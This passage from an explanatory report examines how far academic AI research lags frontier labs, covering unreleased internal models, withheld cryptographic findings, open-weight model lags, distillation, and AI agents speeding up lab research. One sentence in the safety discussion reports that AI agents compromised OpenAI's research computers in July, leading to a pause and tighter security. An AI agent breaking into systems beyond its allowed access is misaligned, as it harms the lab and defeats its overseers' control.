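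The November internal model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2. Anthropic's best public score rose by 9.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, so at that pace the public would get a model this good in late February or March 2027. But Anthropic could release it sooner or not at all.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's losses can't be compared directly, because each company used its own text. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. It is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

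A rough calculation suggests that much of Anthropic's speed-up is in models that nobody outside the company can use. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, the loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by 0.022 a year, and from Mythos Preview to the November internal model, by 0.043 a year. This calculation relies on a few data points and would miss a sudden improvement just before April. Still, someone who knew only the released models' losses since April would have seen little sign of an acceleration.

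Outsiders now know that both companies have better models than they sell, but not much about what those models can do. OpenAI's internal model has a loss of 0.732, but nobody can look up which new abilities come with that loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

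OpenAI and Anthropic have also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects things like bank payments and private messages. They told the US government about the weaknesses and have kept the details from the public.

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies didn't announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

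Academic cryptographers now know that weaknesses exist, but not what they affect or how serious they are. Some of them may be building on an assumption that people at two companies know to be false. Telling them the details now could help an attacker before anyone has fixed the affected systems, which is a good reason to wait. The news that the weaknesses exist will also encourage people to look for them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

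### Two secrets that lasted for many years

We know more about some old secrets in cryptography than about recent ones in AI because the people who kept the cryptographic secrets eventually revealed what happened and when.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal paper that this wasn't necessary. Public-key cryptography, as we now call it, lets the recipient publish one key that anyone can use to encrypt a message and keep secret another key that decrypts it. Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT found essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. GCHQ didn't reveal its work until December 1997.

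University researchers therefore caught up with Ellis after nearly seven years and with Cocks after about four. But it took them nearly 28 years to find out that Ellis had been ahead. The disclosure lag can be very different from the time outsiders take to make the same discovery, and a researcher who wants to use an idea will care mostly about the latter.

IBM's secret was a code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the results differ. With enough pairs, the attacker can use patterns in those differences to work out the key. IBM researchers discovered the technique in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, and they made the cipher resistant to it. The NSA already knew the technique, and IBM kept it secret after talking to the agency.

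The Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique, published it in 1990, and noticed that the standard resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed that this was deliberate. Outsiders had been able to study the finished cipher, which contained a clue to the secret, but IBM wouldn't explain how it had chosen certain tables, and for years some wrongly suspected a hidden weakness.

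These secrets lasted because few people knew them and those people weren't free to talk. Someone at GCHQ who talked could go to prison. IBM could sell a strong cipher without explaining why it was strong, and GCHQ made little use of its discovery, so neither had to reveal its secret to customers. Very few outsiders could have made the same discoveries, since hardly any academics worked on cryptography before the mid-1970s.

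A frontier lab would find it harder to keep a training method secret for that long. Many employees have to know a method that the company uses in every big training run, and some of them will later work for a competitor. The company also sells the resulting models, and thousands of capable people elsewhere are trying to work out how it made them. A method that only a handful of employees know could stay secret longer.

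The new cryptographic findings are closer to the old cases. OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict them to a few people, don't need them for a product and are dealing with the same agency that IBM dealt with. But academic cryptography is now a large field, and its researchers have good AI models to help them, so they are unlikely to need 16 years this time.

### Secrets that are missing from the table

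Like Shlegeris's examples, the table can give an end date only for secrets that somebody has disclosed, so its typical lag is too short.

Suppose AI companies made ten important discoveries between January 2022 and the spring of 2026, and five stay secret for six months and five for ten years. Someone who listed the secrets that had come out by December 2026 would find only the five short-lived ones, and would conclude that the average secret lasts six months, when the true average is five and a quarter years.

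Medical researchers have a similar problem when they study how long patients live after a diagnosis, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. They can correct for this because they know how many of these patients there are and how long each has lived so far. Outsiders don't know how many secrets companies are still keeping, so they can't make the same correction. They can only include the secrets they know about in outline, such as how OpenAI trained GPT-4. That secret has already lasted longer than any on the list with a known end date.

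The same problem affects the kinds of secret we can date, because most of the disclosed cases are about what a model could do or the fact that something worked. There is no clear case of a company keeping a failed idea secret and later publishing a full account of it. OpenAI's trouble with pretraining comes closest, but people learned of it mostly through gossip, and then from a curve that doesn't explain what went wrong. If companies never disclose most of their failures, the knowledge that could save a university group the most wasted work may never reach it.

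Other errors could make the lags look too long. Former employees may exaggerate how early they knew something, as could have happened with the scaling laws. Companies also learn many small things and publish them within weeks, but the table leaves these out because nobody thinks of them as secrets.

An evaluator embedded in a company could improve on this evidence without revealing any methods. The evaluator could report how many important discoveries the company hasn't published and how old they are.

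## Whether outsiders can reproduce what they are not told

A secret matters less to outsiders if they can work it out for themselves, as Diffie and Hellman did with public-key cryptography while GCHQ kept its own work on it classified.

### How a method gets out

Sometimes outsiders can reproduce something just from seeing that it works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister did.

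Outsiders can also examine the product. They can roughly estimate a model's size from how fast it writes, since bigger models usually take longer over each token. Its vocabulary can hint at its training data. Some researchers have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse and drawn a family tree, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI isn't sure how far to trust this, and outsiders can't learn much from these methods about how to train the model.

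You can learn more from an open-weight model. The developer has to publish its exact architecture, because nobody could run the model without it, and many developers also describe the stages of training. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 with reinforcement learning first on reasoning, then on agentic tasks, then on general tasks. Developers disclose less about their data. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which includes the information about data that the standard definition of open source requires.

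Finally, a developer can use distillation to copy some of a stronger model's abilities.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind described the program in outline, but didn't publish the full method until 15 July 2021. On the same day a small academic team, led from the University of Washington, published a program called RoseTTAFold that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

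The team knew that AlphaFold 2 compared a protein with its relatives in other species, used attention, and went straight to a 3D structure, and that its final part worked the same way however the protein was turned. But Epoch AI notes that the team didn't know the detailed architecture, the formula for the error that training reduces, or DeepMind's training tricks. It had to come up with its own. Its network works on the protein's sequence, the distances between the protein's parts, and their 3D positions at the same time, and passes information among the three.

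RoseTTAFold's final training run took four weeks on 64 GPUs, or about 43,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $130,000, not counting salaries or trial runs. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2, though this depends on a guess about how efficiently the chips ran. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% for similarity to the true structures and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

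The result is impressive, but the conditions were about as good as outsiders could hope for. The team had worked on protein structures for many years, the training data were public, and anyone could check a prediction against a known structure. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the example used earlier for a frontier language model, needs about 70,000 times as much compute as RoseTTAFold did. We also don't know how long the team would have taken to close the last ten points, because DeepMind then published its method.

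### The reasoning models that followed o1

After OpenAI released o1-preview, several competitors produced reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. This is believable if Anthropic already had the chips, the training software and some experiments of its own, and mainly needed to know that the idea was worth a serious effort.

DeepSeek is the best case to study because it published what it did. It mostly had to work out what to reward. Many outsiders had guessed that OpenAI scored every step of its model's reasoning, or had the model search a tree of possible solutions. DeepSeek tried versions of both and reported that neither had worked well. It succeeded with a simpler method, which was to give its model problems with answers that a computer could check, let it write at length, and reward it mainly for getting the final answer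 right. The model attempted each problem several times, and training favoured the attempts that did better than the group's average. The model learned to check its work and try other approaches without first seeing examples of this.

DeepSeek later said the reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. Neither figure includes the cost of earlier experiments. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth as much total training compute as o1, but it calls its o1 figure speculative.

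R1 may not have been a fully independent rediscovery. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning and training on it, as Lambert recounts in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* But the published method works whether or not the accusation is true. Within days of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley used the method to teach a small model to solve number puzzles for about $30. Once they had been told what to reward, they didn't need a frontier model or a large cluster.

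### Catching up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the frontier labs' compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the labs' methods or distilling their models. These approaches narrow the gap only if they help developers with less compute more than they help the labs, because a tenfold gap stays tenfold if everyone becomes twice as efficient.

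Poorer developers have a good reason to invent methods that save compute, and may take more risks because their failed runs cost less. DeepSeek's way of comparing groups of attempts is a good example of what they can do. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some inventions, including the transformer, save more in larger runs. Epoch AI adds that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, though it acknowledges that those discoveries might not have required much compute. The list would also look less one-sided if it included attention. Still, there is no obvious reason why poorer developers should invent faster than rich ones.

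Copying spares a developer some exploration, but it takes time. Even a developer that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can also copy from followers, especially those who publish their models. Economists have estimated that when other companies working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2–3%. This estimate doesn't measure AI progress, but Epoch AI doubts that such an effect could make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

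Distillation helps the most. DeepSeek trained several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. Epoch AI compared their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
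| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The examples came to around 4 billion tokens. One pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s could do in three days. Many university groups could afford that.

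Epoch AI estimates that the distilled models matched the GPQA scores of models with several times as much pretraining compute, and the MATH scores of models with more than a hundred times as much. This large difference suggests that distillation transfers some abilities much better than others, so one test can be very misleading about how much compute it saves. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold across a broad range of tests. It concludes that all three approaches together probably don't make up for a tenfold gap, though it doesn't rule this out if there is another breakthrough as big as reasoning.

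Epoch AI was writing about companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 5,800 times as much computing power as a university with 300 chips. If distillation let the university do five times as much with its chips, OpenAI's advantage would still be more than a thousandfold.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to measure the lag, has to compare models that never took the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the model's ability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

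score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α controls how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty gets 50%. Ho and colleagues found the values that best fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests.

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best closed model wasn't clearly better. The average lag was four months. But this method counts the open model as having caught up when the scores are close. If it has to score higher than the closed model, which is what most people would mean by catching up, the lag is six months.

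The newest estimate of the lag, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is shorter and uses a different index. Raschka found that the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December, up from 64 when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so the figure depends on when it is measured. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175.

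Open models do worse on some kinds of work. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind the frontier, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Open models also lag further behind closed ones on tests their developers can't prepare for. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared nine tests with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. So an estimate of three or four months is probably too low for an academic using an open model on a new problem.

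Open models may be good at more than tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that two open-weight models from the summer of 2026, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do much of the programming that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

All these lags start from the closed model's release, so they leave out the time when only the company had it.

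### What a distilled model's score hides

The lag in ability can be much shorter than the lag in methods. When DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning, the model scored 47% on AIME. When it trained the same model on R1's answers instead, the model scored 72.6%. A developer with R1's answers could therefore get the higher score without doing any reinforcement learning, though someone who saw only the scores might think that developer was better at it.

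There is good evidence that companies distil other companies' models on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs.

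It is harder to tell how much this explains. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges, which Interconnects considers too few to have much effect. Moonshot and MiniMax could have got 150–400 billion tokens from their exchanges, compared with about 20 billion in the set of worked examples used for Olmo 3. But more data isn't always better, and researchers have often found that training a model on a strong model's answers makes it worse.

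Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation matters less than it used to. It is most useful early in post-training, to give the model a start in an unfamiliar subject. The developer then does a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts, so the developer can't substitute attempts by another model such as Claude. The developer also needs the teacher model's full reasoning, which companies now try to hide. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have helped much with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, though both were close to the frontier.

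That is a good reason not to dismiss the open-weight developers' own methods. Those methods may even be better than their models make them look, because a company with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would still make a weaker model. Some of the lag is therefore due to compute rather than secrets.

We would learn more if frontier labs stopped selling access to their best models, as some of their employees have discussed. Open-weight developers would then have to distil from older models. Keeping up anyway would mean their methods are good, while falling behind would suggest they had depended on their competitors' spending. Artzi worries about that dependence in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. If the claims about distillation are right, companies with closed models have in effect been paying for much of the development of open ones.

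### What a university can do with open weights

A university group that wants to study Kimi K3.1 Pro needs enough GPU memory to run it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives its size as 3 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, these take up 6,000 gigabytes. Holding them would take 75 H100s, almost a third of Stanford's Marlowe cluster. Compressing them to 4 bits each would reduce this to 19 H100s.

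Further training is harder. The usual method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 600 H100s for the whole model, which is more than twice what Marlowe has. Researchers can instead train a small set of added parameters and keep the original ones fixed, but that limits how much they can change the model.

Smaller models are often good enough for research. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. For example, a group that studies how models represent facts may not mind being a year behind.

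Universities can also distil. The big companies' terms of service forbid using their models' outputs to build competing models, and academics used to worry about this a lot. Interconnects reports that the worry faded in 2024 and that no company had taken action against a smaller developer. An academic can avoid the question by using an open-weight model as the teacher, if its licence allows this.

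### Fully open models

A group that has only a model's weights can't find out what data the model was trained on, or how it would have turned out with different data. To do that, the group needs a fully open model, whose developer also publishes the training data and code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four developers of such models: Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Marin. Nvidia's Nemotron models come close, but Nvidia publishes only some of the data.

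Ai2's Olmo is the best-known fully open language model. With Olmo 3, Ai2 released the data, code, training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. GeekWire reports that Ai2 trained it on far fewer tokens than comparable models, in some cases a sixth as many. If two models are the same size, training one on a sixth as many tokens takes a sixth of the computing.

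The real saving is smaller because Ai2 also used other models to write some of the training text, which took millions of GPU-hours on a government supercomputer as well as cloud credits from NAIRR. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 6 trillion tokens takes about 800,000 H100-hours at the speed assumed earlier. The supercomputer's chips are slower than H100s, but writing the text may well have taken as much computing as training the model. Epoch AI therefore treats a factor of six as the most that Olmo 3's methods could have saved.

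Ai2 is still working on language models in late 2026. In October it released Olmo-core 3, code for training large models that use only some of their parameters for each token, but its announcements from August to November don't include a new Olmo language model. The money for this work comes largely from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, which awarded Ai2 $152 million in 2025, according to Ai2's *NSF OMAI*.

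Some of Olmo's leaders have left. Lambert, who co-led the project, writes in *Farewell Ai2*, on Interconnects, that after Olmo 3 he never managed to start another big project there in the later stages of training. In October he launched Trillium Labs to support open research on frontier AI. But Ai2 has the new programme's computers running, and at least one member of the original Olmo team has come back.

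Universities have also built a fully open model with public money. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, with the weights, data and training code. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more compute than Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, yet Apertus was much weaker at mathematics, which shows that a big training run guarantees little by itself. The Swiss team did have other aims, such as covering more than a thousand languages and respecting websites' requests not to use their text, and it didn't train the model to reason at length.

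It is hard to give one figure for how far fully open models are behind the frontier. According to Ai2 (2025), Olmo 2 32B became the first fully open model to beat GPT-4o mini, in March 2025. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4o mini is about as capable as the original GPT-4, so fully open models took roughly two years to reach that level. Olmo 3.1, released in December 2025, did better and was comparable to Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model of similar size that Alibaba had released in late April 2025. But Qwen3 32B is now about 19 months old and was already weaker than the best closed models at release, so anyone still using Olmo 3.1 is probably more than a year and a half behind the frontier.

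### Using a result and knowing why it works

For some research, an old model with public training data is more useful than a new one without it. One example is the earlier question of whether extra computer code in the training data makes a model better at logic. A group could only guess the answer with Kimi, but with Olmo 3 it could start from a checkpoint near the end of pretraining and continue training twice, once with the extra code and once without. If each continuation used 100 billion tokens, each would take about two days on Marlowe, compared with more than four months to train the 32-billion-parameter model from the beginning.

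Such an experiment can show that code caused an improvement. Most users of a frontier model don't know whether this is true of the model they use. The experiment wouldn't show whether code matters more at the start of training or whether the result holds for a model a hundred times as big, both of which a frontier lab could test.

Even Olmo 3 has parts that outsiders can't explain, because other developers' models wrote some of its training text. Researchers can read that text but can't always find out how those models learned to write it. Lambert reports that Ai2 and another open project struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller one often worked better. They could choose the smaller teacher, but they didn't have a good explanation for why it worked better.

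Answering questions like this one doesn't always require a frontier lab's resources. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, warns that the full post-training of a frontier model is quickly becoming too expensive for most groups, as pretraining did by 2023. But he also thinks the published research has large gaps in ideas that will still matter in five years, and that these are an opportunity for academics.

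## Whether AI systems that do research widen the gap

AI agents now do part of the work of AI research. If everyone had equally good agents, academics would gain a lot, because a professor with a good idea often has nobody to build the software to test it. But a frontier lab can use its new models before anyone else and can afford to run many more copies.

### What OpenAI's agents do

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI, which published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and a follow-up with the same main title in November. In the follow-up, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half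 of tasks* (2026).

OpenAI explained its method in September. An AI classifier reviews the researchers' sessions with their agents and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Excluding them could push the rate up or down, depending on whether failures are harder to recognise than successes.

Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over to agents, and their choices changed during the year. That change alone could have raised the success rate substantially. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Suppose researchers handed over only those two kinds of task. If checks went from 10% of the total to 40%, the success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI released several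 better models between March and October, so the agents surely did improve, but we can't tell how much of the doubling is due to better agents.

The growth in use is easier to measure. At the list prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used $14 worth of AI a day in late March, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). That rose to just over $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October, when the heaviest users reached $23,000. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found a pace roughly consistent with these figures.

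Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. An agent that runs for eight hours without making progress also counts as a workday, so this figure doesn't measure useful work. But the researchers seem to value the help. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

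The same researchers complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' judgement of what is worth trying. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If agents start to supply ideas as well as code, that matters a great deal to universities, because ideas are what optimists expect them to contribute.

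### What the same help would cost a university

At 250 working days a year, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year per researcher. The US National Science Foundation's CAREER award for junior professors starts at $400,000 over five years in computer science. A professor who used agents as much as the median OpenAI researcher does would spend $400,000 in about eight months. If the professor and six students all used agents at that rate, they would need $4.2 million a year, about as much as it would cost to rent a cluster the size of Stanford's Marlowe.

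The comparison is somewhat unfair to universities. OpenAI pays only the cost of running the chips, not its own list prices. Academics can also buy flat-rate subscriptions, which usually include more use than the same money would buy at list prices. But subscriptions have limits, and a group that runs agents day and night will soon reach them.

US federal grant rules let a grant pay for model use that is reasonable, necessary for the project and consistent with the university's own policies. But they make model use more expensive than hardware, because under the 2024 revision a university adds overhead to services it buys but not to most equipment that costs $10,000 or more. At a 50% overhead rate, $100,000 of model use takes $150,000 out of a grant, while a $100,000 server takes $100,000.

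Timing is probably a bigger problem. Professors write their budgets a year or more before they spend the money. A professor who budgeted to match OpenAI's use of AI in late March 2026 would have asked for about $3,500 a year per researcher, but by October would have needed $600,000. Professors can usually move money from one part of a grant to another, but most grant money is there to pay students.

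### How a head start could grow

Acharya and Delaney expected a lab's best internal model to help it build a better one sooner, and The Rundown AI considers early use of such a model a substantial competitive advantage. Some evidence suggests that this has begun. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 26% figure is up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

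METR's assessment of Anthropic, which measured results instead of activity, found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to Globaia, METR found that the gain came mainly from AI helping people. The agents couldn't yet make very important contributions to the main parts of training by themselves, although researchers saw "signs of life".

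Public models speed up outsiders too, so a lab that does research faster with AI doesn't necessarily pull further ahead. Suppose internal agents let a lab make two years of progress at the old pace in one year, while public agents let everyone else make 1.7 years of progress. The lab's lead grows by 0.3 years of progress at the old pace, or 3.6 months, which outsiders could cover in about two months at their new pace. If public agents sped outsiders up just as much, the lead wouldn't grow. Its growth depends on how much better the internal models are than the public ones, and how much more the lab can afford to use them.

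Whether AI systems widen the gap depends on how much they speed up research at companies and at universities, and we don't know either well. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that public evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". University groups don't publish comparable figures, so we can't compare the two speed-ups.

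### Where chips and people hold agents back

Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the formula for research progress that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, worked out what this would mean in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. With the same number of chips, employees who worked four times as fast would speed up research by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. Greenblatt assumes that about two thirds of AI progress comes from research and one third from bigger training runs, so AI progress as a whole would be about 1.75 times as fast:

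⅔ × 2.1 + ⅓ ≈ 1.75

He doubted that the employees were working four times as fast, and guessed that they were working about 1.55 times as fast. People who use agents tend to take on work that agents are good at, including code that nobody would have bothered to write before. If you ask them how long this week's work would have taken without AI, they give a large number, but some of that work wasn't worth much. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written just before Anthropic announced Mythos, Greenblatt estimated that AI was making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast and AI progress only 1.15–1.2 times as fast.

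Under his formula, a university group with equally good agents would speed up by the same factor as a lab, so the ratio between them would not change. That probably overstates the gain for universities. A group with eight GPUs may already have more ideas than it can test, and agents would mostly add to the backlog. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. If AI makes research labour cheap for everyone, whoever has the most chips for experiments will have the advantage.

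People are the other limit. At Anthropic, Claude writes code faster than engineers can review it, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times as fast it gets. If writing code takes 70% of a project and agents do it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 2.7 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it 3.3 times as fast. In OpenAI's data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the first half of 2026 needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a tiny share of what agents wrote. METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding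 up further over the next year.

Safety problems can interrupt a lab too. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research computers, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it restricted work on Astra to more secure machines. The number of GPUs running Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop. The restrictions left few chips idle, but researchers had to do some of their work without the best model.

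Agents may also cut off internships, one of the ways academics learn what companies know. In July 2026 The Information reported that young AI researchers were queuing at OpenAI's conference booth, though the company was likely to offer few internships. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said he would choose the GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. A student who doesn't get an internship misses three months of seeing how a frontier lab works.

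### What a lag in months is worth

One way to measure the advantage of early access is to compare the length of the tasks that models can do. METR defines a model's time horizon as the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon doubles every d months, a model m months ahead has a time horizon 2^(m/d) times as long.

METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, calculated from METR's updated data that they were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would probably slow down in 2026 or 2027, but METR's own estimate of the doubling time in November 2026 was still about 3.6 months.

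| Lag | If time horizons double every 7 months | If they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

In November the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks. On the faster trend, a lab's internal model that was 2.5 months ahead would have a time horizon of about 44 hours, and one that was six months ahead would have a time horizon of about 86 hours, or more than two working weeks. An academic using an open-weight model four months behind the public frontier would be working with a time horizon of about 12 hours.

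With a six-month wait, the best model available to outsiders used to have a bit more than half the time horizon of the best model overall, and now has less than a third.

A time horizon 1.6 times as long doesn't make research 1.6 times as fast, though. If most of a project consists of two-hour tasks, both models can do nearly all of it. And when a task is too long for the public model, a researcher can often split it in two and check the work in between, which slows her down but doesn't stop her. METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check, which much research lacks.

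### What academics can use

The best public models are sometimes better than a particular lab's private ones. In April, Greenblatt thought it possible that Anthropic's public models were more useful to engineers than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, an academic who paid for Claude would have had more help than an OpenAI researcher who used only OpenAI's models. Outsiders have an advantage because they can choose the best model on the market, while a lab may be limited to its own. They would lose this advantage if the leading companies stopped releasing their best models.

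Much of the difference in use arises with public products rather than secret models. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared how people inside and outside OpenAI use Codex, which anyone can buy. Nearly everyone at OpenAI used it, and in June 2026 the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as much text and code with AI as in the previous November. Outside the company, fewer people used it and use was more uneven. An academic could copy many of these habits with the public product. The obstacles are the cost and having fewer colleagues who can show her how to run four agents at once.

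Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a particular benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that also holds for research agents, the help that cost $2,400 a day in October 2026 will cost about $185 a day a year later. That is $46,000 a year, roughly a doctoral student's stipend. After two years it would cost $14 a day. Academics could therefore soon afford as much help as OpenAI's researchers have now.

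But OpenAI benefits from the same fall in prices. Its researchers' use, valued at list prices, grew about 170-fold between late March and October. In a year or two, a university group with a fixed budget could match what the median OpenAI researcher uses today, yet be further behind the median OpenAI researcher than it is now. Whether this matters depends on the problem. If an agent as good as today's can solve it, the university group can do so once the price is low enough, unless someone at a company already has.

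Companies also give some access away. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free use of the most advanced models in ChatGPT. This should help many researchers who would otherwise use an old or free model, which is a common weakness in academic studies. But their access can't be close to what OpenAI's own staff get. At $2,400 a day each, 100,000 academics would use $60 billion worth of AI a year at list prices, more than the roughly $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute in 2026. Researchers who depend on free access also have to plan for when it ends.

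### Three results from the autumn of 2026

Academics should do best in mathematics and theoretical computer science, because there they need few chips for experiments and can check a result by reading the proof. Three breakthroughs from the autumn of 2026 came about in quite different ways.

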